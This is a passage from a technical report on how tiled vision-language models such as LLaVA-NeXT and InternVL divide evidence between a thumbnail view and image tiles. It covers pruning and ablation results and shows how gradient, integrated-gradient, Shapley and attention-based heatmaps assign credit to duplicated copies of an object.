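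Sequence length matters less in the InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD ablation. That model uses 144 tokens each for the thumbnail and every tile, so with nine tiles the thumbnail is only a tenth of the image tokens.

When tiles or the thumbnail are removed, a wrong answer could come from the unfamiliar format rather than from missing information, and this is harder to rule out. LLaVA-NeXT's preprocessing never produces a thumbnail alone or with only one tile, since its smallest canvas has two tiles. Deleting the thumbnail also moves the tile tokens to the start of the visual sequence, where the thumbnail tokens normally are. Replacing the thumbnail with a plain grey image would keep the layout but would also be unfamiliar to the model.

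InternVL would be a better model for testing the thumbnail alone. Its preprocessing adds no thumbnail to a one-tile image, so the model already handles single-view input. An experimenter could limit a large picture to one tile, which amounts to giving the model only the thumbnail, and compare its answers with the ones it gives for the normal grid. There is no equally natural way to give InternVL several tiles without a thumbnail.

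Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers, because removing part of the input can correct some answers and spoil others. Li, Chen and colleagues counted both kinds of change after pruning. In LLaVA-1.5, there were half to two-thirds as many newly correct answers as newly wrong ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, with 20 percent of its tokens kept, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Neither model uses tiles, but the same could happen when a view is removed. If it did on POPE, the net loss of 2.9 points with the thumbnail alone would mean that between 5.8 and 8.7 percent of the answers had changed from right to wrong. Publishing the answers to each question under each input would show whether this happened, without new experiments.

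### What survives pruning

Pruning methods delete most of the visual tokens to save computation. Wei and colleagues compared eight of them on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, keeping 10 percent of the visual tokens, or 288, which is half as many as the thumbnail has. Depending on the method, the model kept on average 89.0 to 94.8 percent of its full performance. With their own method, it scored 87.8 on POPE, slightly higher than with all the tokens, and 58.1 on TextVQA, down from 61.4.

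At this budget, POPE scores ranged from 71.7 to 87.8 depending on which tokens were kept. FastV scored lowest. It ranks tokens by the language model's attention, so it tends to favour later positions regardless of what they show. Wei and colleagues also give an example in which another method removes most of the tokens that show a chair, and the model then answers a question about the chair incorrectly.

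These percentages also depend on which full-input score is used as the baseline. Liu and colleagues' own method scores 60.9 on TextVQA with a quarter of the tokens. That is 94 percent of the full-input score in their paper, but 99 percent of the full-input score in Wei and colleagues' paper, which reuses the 60.9 result.

Good performance with 10 percent of the visual tokens doesn't show that one view can replace the other, because these pruning methods usually keep some tokens from both. Repetition within a view also helps. Li, Chen and colleagues retested models on questions they had answered correctly with their full input, this time deleting visual tokens at random. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a single view, still answered about 80 percent correctly with 64 of its 576 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT-7B also kept about 80 percent with 160 tokens, roughly 7 percent of a typical input. The two sets of benchmarks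 differ slightly, but much of the robustness evidently doesn't depend on a second view.

Random deletion is still useful for comparing tasks, since it doesn't depend on how well a method chooses tokens. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the paper gives the number of random tokens at which the model keeps roughly 95 or 90 percent of its correct answers.

| Benchmark | Tokens in the full input | Random tokens for 95% | Random tokens for 90% |
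|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 2,250 | 571 | 260 |
| MMBench | 1,927 | 617 | 174 |
| GQA | 2,239 | 1,482 | 653 |
| TextVQA | 2,310 | 1,951 | 1,478 |

Keeping 95 percent of correct answers takes 84 percent of the tokens on TextVQA but only 25 percent on POPE. GQA, whose questions cover objects, their attributes and the relations between them, falls in between. Part of the difference comes from the answer format, because a model that has lost the visual evidence can still guess correctly on POPE's yes-or-no questions and MMBench's multiple-choice ones, but it rarely guesses the exact words on a sign.

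The same study shows how much individual questions vary. The researchers repeated each question with ten different random masks, each keeping 320 tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They print the answers to three questions from GQA, all of which the model answered correctly with the full input:

- Asked what is on top of a cabinet, it correctly said "sink" with nine of the ten masks.
- Asked the colour of a sign next to a street light, it said "red", the right answer, with four masks. With the others it said white, yellow or black.
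- Asked what a bird is standing on, it said "table", the right answer, with three masks. It said "chair" with five and "fence" with two.

The researchers chose these questions to show both successes and failures, so the examples don't indicate how common each pattern is. For each question, the paper also lists how many tokens one successful mask and one unsuccessful mask kept in each view. For the sign, the successful mask kept 78 thumbnail tokens and 235 tile tokens, while the unsuccessful one kept 93 and 225. The unsuccessful mask also kept more thumbnail tokens in the other two examples, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend. Which tokens the masks kept probably mattered more than how many came from each view.

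In the 672-pixel image from the earlier worked example, a random mask that keeps 320 of the 2,928 tokens has about an 11 percent chance of keeping any given token. The 84-pixel object has 36 tile tokens and 9 thumbnail tokens. The chance of losing all 9 thumbnail tokens is about 0.89⁹, or 35 percent. The chance is under 2 percent for all 36 tile tokens and about 0.5 percent for all 45 tokens.

An object 28 pixels on a side, aligned with the patches, has only 4 tile tokens and 1 thumbnail token. A random mask deletes all five about 56 percent of the time. Small objects and small print are therefore easily lost under random pruning even if either copy could fully replace the other, which may explain some of TextVQA's sensitivity.

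A researcher who had the objects' outlines could also use the masks to test the copies themselves, sorting the trials by whether any tokens survived from the thumbnail copy, the tile copy, both or neither. For the 84-pixel object, about a third of the masks would remove the thumbnail copy and leave part of the tile copy. Very few would do the reverse, so the researcher would have to remove the tile copy deliberately to test the thumbnail copy alone.

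### Objects that a tile border cuts

In the *HiRes-LLaVA* test described earlier, LLaVA-NeXT did worse on items that crossed a tile border, even though the thumbnail contained an unbroken copy of them. This suggests that the thumbnail's copy is not a good substitute for an intact tile copy.

Other models had similar gaps. *HiRes-LLaVA* reports that Monkey scored 0.574 on items on tile borders and 0.632 on items inside tiles, while XComposer scored 0.592 and 0.680. These results make a quirk of LLaVA-NeXT's training a less likely explanation, though they don't rule out an effect of location.

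Both views can fail on the same image when a task needs fine detail and overall layout at once. In a chart example from the same paper, LLaVA-NeXT assigned a 2017 percentage to 2014 after tiling had put the years and the percentages in different tiles. The thumbnail contained both, but its print may have been too small to read.

The test doesn't show how much the thumbnail helped with the items that LLaVA-NeXT got right. The model may have recognised a bear split across tiles from the thumbnail, or it may have combined the pieces in the tiles. Running the test again without the thumbnail would help distinguish these explanations. If the thumbnail was making up for the cuts, scores for items on tile borders should fall much further than scores for items inside tiles. Varying the size of the items as well would make the result more useful.

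### Which tasks and which objects

The strongest evidence that either view can replace the other comes from questions about whether an ordinary object is present. On POPE, which asks such questions, the thumbnail alone scored 84.7 in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the tiles alone did better than the thumbnail in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If the two set-ups are comparable and the scores are plain accuracies, each view alone gets at most about 15 percent of the questions wrong, so at least 69 percent must be answered correctly whichever view is used alone.

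That figure overstates the number of substitutable copies, because some of the correct answers are guesses and many POPE questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture. Those objects have no copies, so a correct "no" isn't evidence that one copy can substitute for another. A stricter count would use only objects that are present and only questions that the model gets wrong when both copies are gone.

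Reading text is the clearest case where the thumbnail can't replace the tiles. With the thumbnail alone, a model still scores 54.1 on TextVQA, probably in part because some of the lettering is large. Either view may well be enough to read a shop name that fills a third of the picture, but the telephone number below it requires the tiles.

The thumbnail seems to work better for questions about the scene as a whole, but the evidence comes mainly from MMBench. MMBench mixes many kinds of questions, so the results don't show which of them need the thumbnail. There is even less evidence about relations between objects. Models need more random tokens on GQA than on POPE, which shows that GQA's questions are more sensitive to lost detail. It doesn't show which view that detail came from.

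None of these experiments sorts its results by object size, so conclusions about size have to come from token counts and the differences between tasks. For a 672-pixel image in LLaVA-NeXT, reasonable predictions would be:

| Object's width in the tiles | Tokens if square and aligned (tile / thumbnail) | Likely relation between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 28 pixels | up to 4 / about 1 | Often only the tile copy is enough, especially for text |
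| About 84 pixels | 36 / 9 | Either is probably enough to name a familiar object, but not to read print on it |
| About 280 pixels, inside one tile | 400 / 100 | Either is probably enough for most questions about the object as a whole |
| More than 336 pixels | always split / more than 144 | The thumbnail copy is probably better for overall shape, the tile copy for detail |

The boundaries are rough and would shift with the grid, because with more tiles the same object gets more tile tokens but no more thumbnail tokens. An experimenter could test the predictions on images with outlined objects by ablating the thumbnail copy, the tile copy or both, and asking the same question each time. Sorting the answers by the number of thumbnail tokens each object covers would show roughly how large an object must be before its thumbnail copy is enough.

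## How credit for an answer is divided between the copies

Researchers often display attribution scores as a heatmap over the picture. In a tiled model, an object has two sets of scores, one for its thumbnail copy and one for its tile copy. The size of these scores depends on how the model uses the copies, on the attribution method, and on how many tokens each copy has. Few published heatmaps show the two views separately, so the evidence for these effects comes mostly from arithmetic rather than experiments on tiled models.

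### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The three formulas for a pair of copies (either suffices, each adds half, both needed) clearly show what the method contributes. Each formula computes a score f from g, the presence of the thumbnail copy, and l, the presence of the tile copy. Gradient methods also need values of g and l between 0 and 1, which can represent a partly faded copy.

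A plain gradient is the slope of the score at the actual input, where both copies are fully present (g = l = 1). For the thumbnail copy, this is ∂f/∂g, the rate at which the score changes as that copy alone starts to fade. If either copy suffices, f = g + l − gl and the slope is 1 − l, which is 0. If each copy adds half, the slope is 1/2. If the model needs both, f = gl and the slope is l, which is 1. The tile copy gets the same values. When either copy suffices, a gradient heatmap can therefore leave an object dark in both views even though the model couldn't answer without at least one of them.

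Integrated gradients avoid this blind spot by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance between the two. With an empty baseline that distance is 1 for each copy, and both copies fade in together, so g = l = t:

IG_g = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂g dt, with the slope taken at g = l = t

The slope along the path is 1 − t if either copy suffices, 1/2 if each adds half, and t if both are necessary, so the average is 1/2 in all three cases.

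Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. An experimenter adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each part arrives. Two copies allow only two orders:

φ_g = ½ [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]

| For each copy | Either suffices | Each adds half | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
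| Plain gradient at the full input | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradient from an empty baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rise in score when the copy arrives first | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rise in score when the copy arrives second | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide up the whole difference in output between the full input and the empty one, which is 1 here. The formulas treat the two copies alike, so each gets half. An even split therefore doesn't show whether either copy is enough alone, their effects add together, or both are needed.

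The two methods agree here because f is linear in g and in l separately. In a real network they can disagree. Suppose the thumbnail copy stays unreadable for longer than the tile copy as both fade in, so that f = 1 − (1 − g²)(1 − l). Either complete copy still suffices, so the Shapley values are still 1/2 each, but integrated gradients give the thumbnail copy 1/3 and the tile copy 2/3. An uneven split can therefore come from the order in which the copies become readable during the fade, which has little to do with how the model uses the complete image.

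### An index that separates the three cases

The Shapley interaction index compares what one copy adds when the other is present with what it adds when the other is missing:

I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For two copies, the interaction between them equals the coefficient c in the formula ag + bl + cgl. It is −1 if either copy is enough on its own, 0 if each adds half, and 1 if the model needs both.

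The index is most useful alongside the Shapley values. It is also 0 when the model answers entirely from the tiles, but the Shapley values are then 0 for the thumbnail copy and 1 for the tile copy. In general the Shapley values are a + c/2 and b + c/2, so together with the index they determine a, b and c. All of these numbers come from four runs of the model: one with both copies, one with only the thumbnail copy, one with only the tile copy, and one with neither.

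When the input has n parts, the index averages the same comparison over every set S of the other parts:

I(i, j) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

Here v is the model's score for a set of parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure the score. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 25 percent with neither copy, 50 percent with either one and 100 percent with both. Each copy doubles the probability, so on a logarithmic scale the contributions add and the index is 0. On the probability scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the index is 1/3, which suggests that the copies partly depend on each other. Studies that report an interaction between copies should state which scale they used.

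### From copies to tokens

Heatmaps usually display a score for each token, so the number of tokens in a copy also matters. In the earlier example of a 672-pixel image in LLaVA-NeXT, an 84-pixel object has 9 thumbnail tokens and 36 tile tokens. If each copy gets half the credit, a thumbnail token gets 0.5/9, or about 0.056, and a tile token gets 0.5/36, or about 0.014. All nine thumbnail tokens would rank above the tile tokens, so a researcher who kept only the top fifth of the object's tokens would discard the whole tile copy and might conclude that the model reads the object from the thumbnail.

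This effect is the same size for this object in InternVL, but in later versions of AnyRes an object can have 9 or even 36 tile tokens for each thumbnail token, and the gap in credit per token grows accordingly.

Duplication also makes comparisons with single-view models misleading. In a model that receives only the thumbnail, the object's nine tokens would share all of the credit, or 0.111 each. When tiles supply an equally good second copy, each thumbnail token's score halves, even if the model can still use the thumbnail copy as well as before.

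Attention weights behave differently. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, calculate the attention from the last word of a text to the image and text tokens as

a = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d)

where q is a vector for the last word, K contains a vector for each token, and d is the length of these vectors. Softmax converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Language models calculate many such sets of weights, one for each attention head, and they have several heads in every layer.

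The attention a copy receives is the sum of the weights of its tokens. If all 45 tokens of the object receive equal attention, the tile copy gets 36/45, or 80 percent, because it has more tokens. For the copies to receive equal totals, each thumbnail token would need four times the weight of a tile token, so its value before the softmax would have to be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. For the same model, a heatmap of individual tokens can therefore show higher weights on the thumbnail while a table of totals shows more attention on the tiles.

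Attention weights also can't be worked out from f, because the formula for attention doesn't include the answer. A copy can receive a lot of attention without affecting what the model writes.

The even split between copies depends on treating each copy as a single part. Shapley values can be very different if each token is a separate part. Suppose the model needs one complete copy, and either will do. When an experimenter adds the 45 tokens in random order, the token that first completes a copy gets the credit. The thumbnail copy is completed first whenever the last token added belongs to the tile copy. Since 36 of the 45 tokens are tile tokens, the thumbnail copy gets 80 percent of the credit.

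If any single token is enough, the credit goes to whichever token comes first, and the tile copy gets 80 percent. Real models probably fall between these extremes, so a Shapley split over tokens partly reflects how much of each copy the model needs.

### Adding the two copies on the image

A common-sense remedy is to project both sets of scores onto the original picture and add them. In the 672-pixel example, each thumbnail token covers the same area as four tile tokens, so the researcher gives a quarter of its score to each of the four cells it covers, then adds the tile scores. Each of the object's 36 cells gets 0.014 from the thumbnail and 0.014 from the tiles, and their scores add up to 1. This restores the object's full credit and removes the fourfold advantage of the thumbnail tokens.

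The division by four is easy to miss because ordinary image resizing copies each original value into the larger grid's cells instead of splitting it among them. Without the division, each cell would get 0.056 from the thumbnail and 0.014 from the tiles. The total over the object would be 2.5, with 80 percent coming from the thumbnail.

Adding the two copies' scores doesn't correct plain gradients. If either copy suffices, both gradients are 0, so their sum is 0. The gradient for the original picture's pixels is also 0, because each pixel feeds both views and its gradient already combines the two. In the three cases, the object's gradients add up to 0, 1 and 2, although the object is equally necessary in all of them.

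For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the sum is always a + b + c = 1, so the object gets the same total whether the model uses only the thumbnail, uses only the tiles or needs both. Adding can also hide a conflict between the views. If a blurry thumbnail copy makes the correct answer slightly less likely, it might get −0.2 and the tile copy 1.2, but the combined map would still give the object a score of 1.

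### One mask for both copies

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, keep the copies together from the start. Their method looks for a mask over the original picture, with one value per pixel. The mask M mixes the picture I with a fully blurred version Ĩ:

I × M + Ĩ × (1 − M)

The method adjusts M until blurring the chosen region makes the model's original answer much less likely and showing only that region makes it likely again. A penalty keeps the region small and smooth. The method scores the answer using only the words whose probability falls most when the whole picture is blurred, since a model can predict many of the others from grammar.

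Standard cropping code blocks the gradients that this search needs, so Xing and colleagues rewrote the cropping step with differentiable operations. The mask then passes through the same transformations as the picture. In a model with a thumbnail and tiles, blurring an object in the original picture blurs both of its copies.

With one value m for both copies, the three formulas become 2m − m², m and m². All of them rise from 0 to 1, so a search over m can find the object in every case. The search also avoids the blind spot of plain gradients. If either copy suffices, the score hardly changes when the object starts to blur, but it rises steeply when the object first appears in a blurred picture. If the model needs both copies, the reverse is true. The method combines both tests, and when it starts from an intact picture, their slopes add up to 2 for all three formulas. It can therefore locate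 the object under any of the three mechanisms, but it can't show which one the model uses.

To compare heatmaps, Xing and colleagues removed pixels from the picture, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how quickly the answer's probability fell. The deletion score is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better. The insertion score comes from restoring pixels to a blurred picture in the same order, and higher is better. The researchers scaled both so that the original picture scores 1 and the blurred one scores 0.

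They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a single view, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later model that uses AnyRes. Their baselines were Grad-CAM, which uses gradients; T-MM, which combines gradients with attention; and IIA, which extends integrated gradients to a network's internal layers. Each cell below gives the LLaVA-1.5 score, then the LLaVA-OneVision score.

| Method and score | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
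|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, deletion | 0.679 / 0.341 | 0.689 / 0.406 | 0.651 / 0.443 | 0.685 / 0.334 |
| Grad-CAM, insertion | 0.441 / 0.501 | 0.372 / 0.550 | 0.587 / 0.562 | 0.379 / 0.549 |
| T-MM, deletion | 0.778 / 0.528 | 0.869 / 0.575 | 0.869 / 0.594 | 0.808 / 0.589 |
| T-MM, insertion | 0.418 / 0.589 | 0.283 / 0.620 | 0.461 / 0.630 | 0.378 / 0.655 |
| IIA, deletion | 0.401 / 0.576 | 0.333 / 0.621 | 0.457 / 0.660 | 0.371 / 0.541 |
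| IIA, insertion | 0.805 / 0.551 | 0.870 / 0.578 | 0.884 / 0.553 | 0.824 / 0.612 |
| Single mask, deletion | 0.366 / 0.305 | 0.292 / 0.317 | 0.402 / 0.295 | 0.358 / 0.301 |
| Single mask, insertion | 0.811 / 0.778 | 0.953 / 0.870 | 0.965 / 0.924 | 0.864 / 0.803 |

On MMVP, a set of questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, IIA's insertion score on LLaVA-1.5 is 0.805, close to the single mask's 0.811. On LLaVA-OneVision, IIA's score falls to 0.551, while the single mask's falls only to 0.778. IIA also gets worse on the other three benchmarks. Duplication could explain IIA's decline, and a shared mask could prevent it, but these results don't establish either.

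The experiment can't establish this, because the two models differ in more than their tiling. LLaVA-1.5 combines the Vicuna 1.5 language model with a CLIP encoder, whereas LLaVA-OneVision combines Qwen2 with a SigLIP encoder. The other baselines also didn't get worse in the same way. On MMVP, the insertion score rose from 0.441 to 0.501 for Grad-CAM and from 0.418 to 0.589 for T-MM, even though both methods also had to handle two copies.

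The vision system can affect scores even without this kind of duplication. Mini-Gemini-7B uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.5-7B but adds a high-resolution stream instead of tiles. In the same paper, the single-mask method had an insertion score of 0.669 on Mini-Gemini and 0.811 on LLaVA-1.5.

The simple formulas also don't predict the drop. The test removes pixels from the original picture, so both copies disappear together. If they fade gradually, the area under the curve for a single object is 2/3 when either copy suffices, 1/2 when each adds half and 1/3 when the model needs both. Redundancy would therefore raise both the deletion and insertion scores, but IIA's deletion score rose while its insertion score fell. IIA may have ranked the pixels wrongly because of how its internal maps were matched to the tiles, but Xing and colleagues don't describe this matching for the baselines.

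A cleaner experiment would use one model throughout. Researchers could shrink the test pictures to the size of the thumbnail and then enlarge them to fill the tiles, which would create a second copy without adding detail. If IIA did much worse on these inputs than on the thumbnail alone, duplication or the handling of tiles would be a likely cause, though the thumbnail-only runs would also give the model an unfamiliar input format.

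The metrics have their own weaknesses. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) found no consistent trend in the deletion and insertion curves in a small test on eight samples with LLaVA-1.5. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reject such tests because masking the picture changes the text the model writes, so there may be no fixed answer to score. Xing and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the original answer and measuring its probability under each altered picture. They also exclude questions that any of the models could answer about as confidently from a blurred picture, which removes 65 percent of MMVP.

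Xing and colleagues' method could show how the copies interact if it used one mask for the thumbnail and another for the tiles. If the model can answer from either copy, the smallest effective deletion blurs both, while the smallest effective insertion restores only one. If the model needs both copies, blurring one is enough, but the insertion must restore both. Xing and colleagues tested separate masks for deletion and insertion, but not for the thumbnail and tiles.

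### How other heatmap tools treat the two views

Most tools need a single grid of visual tokens, and researchers often avoid tiling to get one. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025), a study of how models recognise emotions, shrank every image to 560 by 560 pixels, partly to avoid tiling artefacts, and drew heatmaps from the 1,600 tokens of the first tile in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Li, Wang and colleagues fixed images at 448 pixels a side for InternVL2.5, which should produce one tile and no thumbnail. Heatmaps made this way show how the model behaves with one view of the image, and it may behave differently with two.

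Token Activation Map, by Li, Wang and colleagues, would also treat duplicates differently from the methods above. It scores each visual token by how strongly the token's final vector points towards a given output word, then subtracts patterns that earlier words in the text can explain. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both copies of a dog can score highly if both contain vectors that point towards "dog". High scores in both views would show that the word can be read from both places, but not that the model used both to produce it.

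Photo agents create similar duplication when they zoom in, because the object then appears in both the whole photo and the crop. The heatmaps in *ViRA* (2026) show only the last crop, or the whole photo if the agent never cropped it. An agent that cropped the photo could therefore still use the whole photo for its final reply, and the heatmap would not show it.

The same work contains a correction that could help with tiled models. It divides each token's share of attention under the actual prompt by the sum of 1/T and the token's share under a request for a general description, where T is the number of image tokens. Suppose that in LLaVA-NeXT, with 576 thumbnail tokens and 2,304 tile tokens, each view received half the attention under both prompts. A thumbnail token would then receive four times the attention of a tile token, but the correction would reduce that ratio to about 1.9.

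Code that takes a fixed number of tokens from the start of the image sequence can accidentally leave out the thumbnail or tiles. Kang and colleagues reshape the first P² image tokens into a square map. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first 576 tokens are the thumbnail, so the map would cover the whole picture but leave out the tiles. In InternVL, the first 256 tokens are the top-left tile, so the map would show only that corner of the picture.

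Their way of choosing attention heads could also work against heads that use both copies. It favours heads whose attention forms few separate patches, as measured by spatial entropy:

H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where P(C) is the fraction of the highlighted tokens that belong to patch C. A head that highlights only one copy of the 84-pixel object has an entropy of 0. A head that highlights both copies perfectly has patches of 9 and 36 tokens and an entropy of 0.50, so it would rank lower. Calculating the entropy for each view separately would fix this.

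*F-LMM* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known tool that runs on LLaVA-NeXT. It trains a small network to outline objects from the attention maps of an otherwise unchanged model. The network receives one map per attention head, but Wu, Jin and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its supplement how they combine the thumbnail and the tiles into one map. The tool scored 66.3 with LLaVA-NeXT-7B on a test of outlining the objects named in a description, compared with 64.8 with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Tiling evidently doesn't prevent useful maps, but the scores don't show which view supplied them.

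F-LMM also scales each map so that its values add up to 1. In the 2024 version of *F-LMM*, this scaling raised the score of a smaller model, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, from 64.5 to 64.9 on the same test. It removes the effect of the input's total length, but it doesn't change the balance between the views if they share a map. Scaling each view separately would remove the information about how attention was divided between them.

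Pheye, the model in *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (Carvalho and Martins, 2025), has a thumbnail and tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. Carvalho and Martins analyse its attention to the thumbnail and to the tiles separately.

Extra tiles helped Pheye most with small text. Carvalho and Martins sorted TextVQA questions by the size of the relevant text and compared four-tile and nine-tile versions of Pheye with the same thumbnail size. In the smaller of two model designs, the extra tiles raised accuracy from 40.67 to 46.83 on the third of questions with the smallest text. Accuracy barely changed on the third with the largest text, from 52.74 to 52.48.

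Pheye's attention is also easier to interpret than LLaVA-NeXT's. Its language model attends to the visual tokens through separate layers. The visual tokens never pass through the language model, so tile tokens can't pick up information from the thumbnail there, as they can in LLaVA-NeXT. The number of tokens still matters, since equal attention to every token would give the tiles 80 percent of the total with four tiles and 90 percent with nine. Pheye also uses separate normalisation layers for thumbnail and tile tokens, which could shift attention between them for reasons unrelated to the picture.

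### Whether split credit is a mistake

One might object that giving each copy of a dog half the credit is fair if both contain the evidence and the model can use either. Half each is also exactly right as an average over the orders in which the copies could be added.

A Shapley value of 1/2 gives a copy half the credit, but removing that copy would halve the score only if each copy adds half. Similarly, a thumbnail token with a score of 0.056 doesn't necessarily matter half as much as a token with a score of 0.111 in a single-view model.

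The objection is harder to defend when a question depends on two objects, such as whether the dog is standing beside door 14. The model can recognise the dog from either copy, but it can read the number only in the tiles. The score is then (g + l − gl)s, where s is 1 if the tile copy of the number is present and 0 if it is missing.

The number and the two copies of the dog can be added in six orders. The number completes the evidence in four of them, and each copy of the dog completes it in one. The number therefore gets 2/3 of the credit and each copy of the dog gets 1/6. The dog's combined credit is 1/3, half the number's, although the model needs both objects to answer.

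This result is reasonable as a measure of which tokens the model can least do without, since the number has no backup, but it is misleading as a measure of which objects in the picture mattered, since the dog loses credit only because of how the software prepared the image. If the experimenter adds and removes both copies of the dog as a single part, the dog and the number get 1/2 each.

Calculating integrated gradients on the original pixels doesn't have the same effect. Both copies of the dog fade in together, but the dog still gets 1/3 of the credit and the number 2/3, because the dog's contribution levels off as its copies become redundant. Averaging over inputs with and without the number also changes the interaction index for the dog's copies from −1 to −1/2, since neither copy helps when the number is missing. Varying the two copies while leaving the rest of the picture intact gives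 −1 again.

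## Why removing one copy can change little

Ablation is a more direct test than an attribution score, but in a tiled model it has much the same limitation as a plain gradient. If a model still answers correctly after an experimenter overwrites an object's tile tokens, the answer may not depend on the object, or the model may have used information about the object from the thumbnail.

The second explanation rests on three premises:

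1. Each copy holds enough information to answer the question.
2. The model, with the weights it has, can get the answer from either copy.
3. The ablation removes only one copy.

When all three hold, the score barely falls, even if the model could not answer without the object.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose a question asks which animal is lying on a sofa. An experimenter records the probability of the right answer with both copies of the animal in the input, with each copy removed in turn, and with both removed. The table shows invented results for two models. The first can identify the animal from either copy, while the second relies mostly on the cat toys on the floor to answer "cat".

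| Copies of the animal present | Model that reads either copy | Model that guesses from the toys |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tiles only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Thumbnail only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Removing the thumbnail copy lowers both models' scores by 0.05, and removing the tile copy lowers them by 0.03. These single ablations don't distinguish the models, but removing both copies lowers the first model's score by 0.85 and the second's by only 0.08. The interaction index, introduced earlier alongside Shapley values, is 0.95 − 0.92 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.77 for the first model and 0 for the second.

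When both copies have been removed, restoring only the thumbnail copy raises the first model's score by 0.82, and restoring only the tile copy raises it by 0.80. The thumbnail copy therefore adds 0.05 to the score when the tile copy is present and 0.82 when it is missing. The difference between these two effects is the interaction.

A stricter version of the test replaces every visual token with an average one, then restores a single copy. Removing a copy from a full picture leaves the sofa, the toys and any traces of the animal in neighbouring tokens. The blank input has none of these, so if restoring nine thumbnail tokens brings back the answer, those tokens must contain enough information to produce it. A failure is harder to interpret because, in the earlier 672-pixel example, the nine tokens would sit among 2,871 identical ones, which is unlike anything in the model's training.

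Part of the gap between the single and joint drops could come from the probability scale, which leaves little room for change near 1. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such ceiling. If each copy contributed half of the log-odds difference between probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, removing one would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.59. In the first model, removing one copy lowers it much less than that, so the copies overlap. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not show this difference, because "cat" would still be the most probable answer at 0.59.

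### The same experiment on InternVL3.5

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, tested all four conditions on InternVL3.5-8B, with at most six tiles per picture. They asked the model to list the objects it saw in photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined everyday objects. They replaced an object's tokens in the thumbnail, the tiles or both with an average token calculated from another photo collection, ImageNet.

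| Object tokens overwritten | Objects named (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | – |
| Thumbnail copy | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Tile copy | 76.7 | 6.6 |
| Both | 33.2 | 50.1 |

Ablating both copies lowered the score about three times as much as the two single ablations combined. The interaction is −34.0 points, or −0.68 as a fraction of the joint drop. This fraction would be 0 if each copy contributed half and −1 if either copy alone were enough, so the result is closer to the second case.

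These averages may combine different kinds of cases, but they put a lower bound on how often either copy was enough. If overwriting tokens only ever turned right answers into wrong ones, the single ablations account for at most 16.1 of the 50.1 points lost in the joint ablation. Under that assumption, the model needed one of the copies for at least 34 percent of the objects, and either was enough.

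Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe this as "strong synergy rather than redundancy", because the model tolerates damage to one view but not to both. By this report's definitions, that is mostly redundancy. If the model had needed to combine the copies, losing one would have done nearly as much harm as losing both. Still, the results when only one copy was lost show that each copy added something for some objects, and small objects were the most sensitive to losing either.

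COCO photographs also make the first premise easy to satisfy. A typical one is 640 by 480 pixels. InternVL's released code would enlarge it to fill a grid three tiles wide and two high, which adds no detail, and shrink it to 448 by 448 for the thumbnail. The thumbnail loses little detail because it keeps 70 percent of the original width and 93 percent of the height. The result may therefore overstate how well the thumbnail copy would work for a photograph several thousand pixels wide.

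### When a premise fails

The first premise fails for tiny text. Suppose a telephone number is readable in the tiles but not in the thumbnail. The scores might be 0.95 with both copies, 0.94 without the thumbnail copy, 0.15 without the tile copy and 0.10 with neither. Removing the thumbnail copy again has almost no effect, but only because that copy contained almost nothing useful. The interaction is −0.04, and the large drop from removing the tile copy shows that the information was in the tiles.

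The second premise depends on training, since a model could learn to read objects from only one view. Once it can answer from the tiles, using a readable thumbnail copy does little to reduce its training errors, so training does little to teach it to use that copy. This outcome is less likely because the same encoder, projector and language model process both views, so a skill learned on one should partly carry over to the other. Variation in the training pictures also makes it less likely, since some show an object clearly in only one view.

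In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment, the second premise held for many objects. The result may not apply to LLaVA-NeXT, which, unlike InternVL, never receives only one view in normal use.

A model that has learned to use both copies can still make mistakes when one is missing. If an average token replaces the tile tokens that show a dog, the dog appears only in the thumbnail, and the model may treat its absence from the tiles as evidence against a dog. Some of the 9.5 and 6.6 points could come from such a conflict. The choice of replacement matters in other settings too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs gave opposite results for the same neurons. An experimenter should try at least two kinds of replacement before interpreting a small effect.

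The third premise fails when the mask covers both copies, so the effect should then be large. Schaumlöffel and colleagues masked both copies in their main experiment and tested the views separately only in a follow-up.

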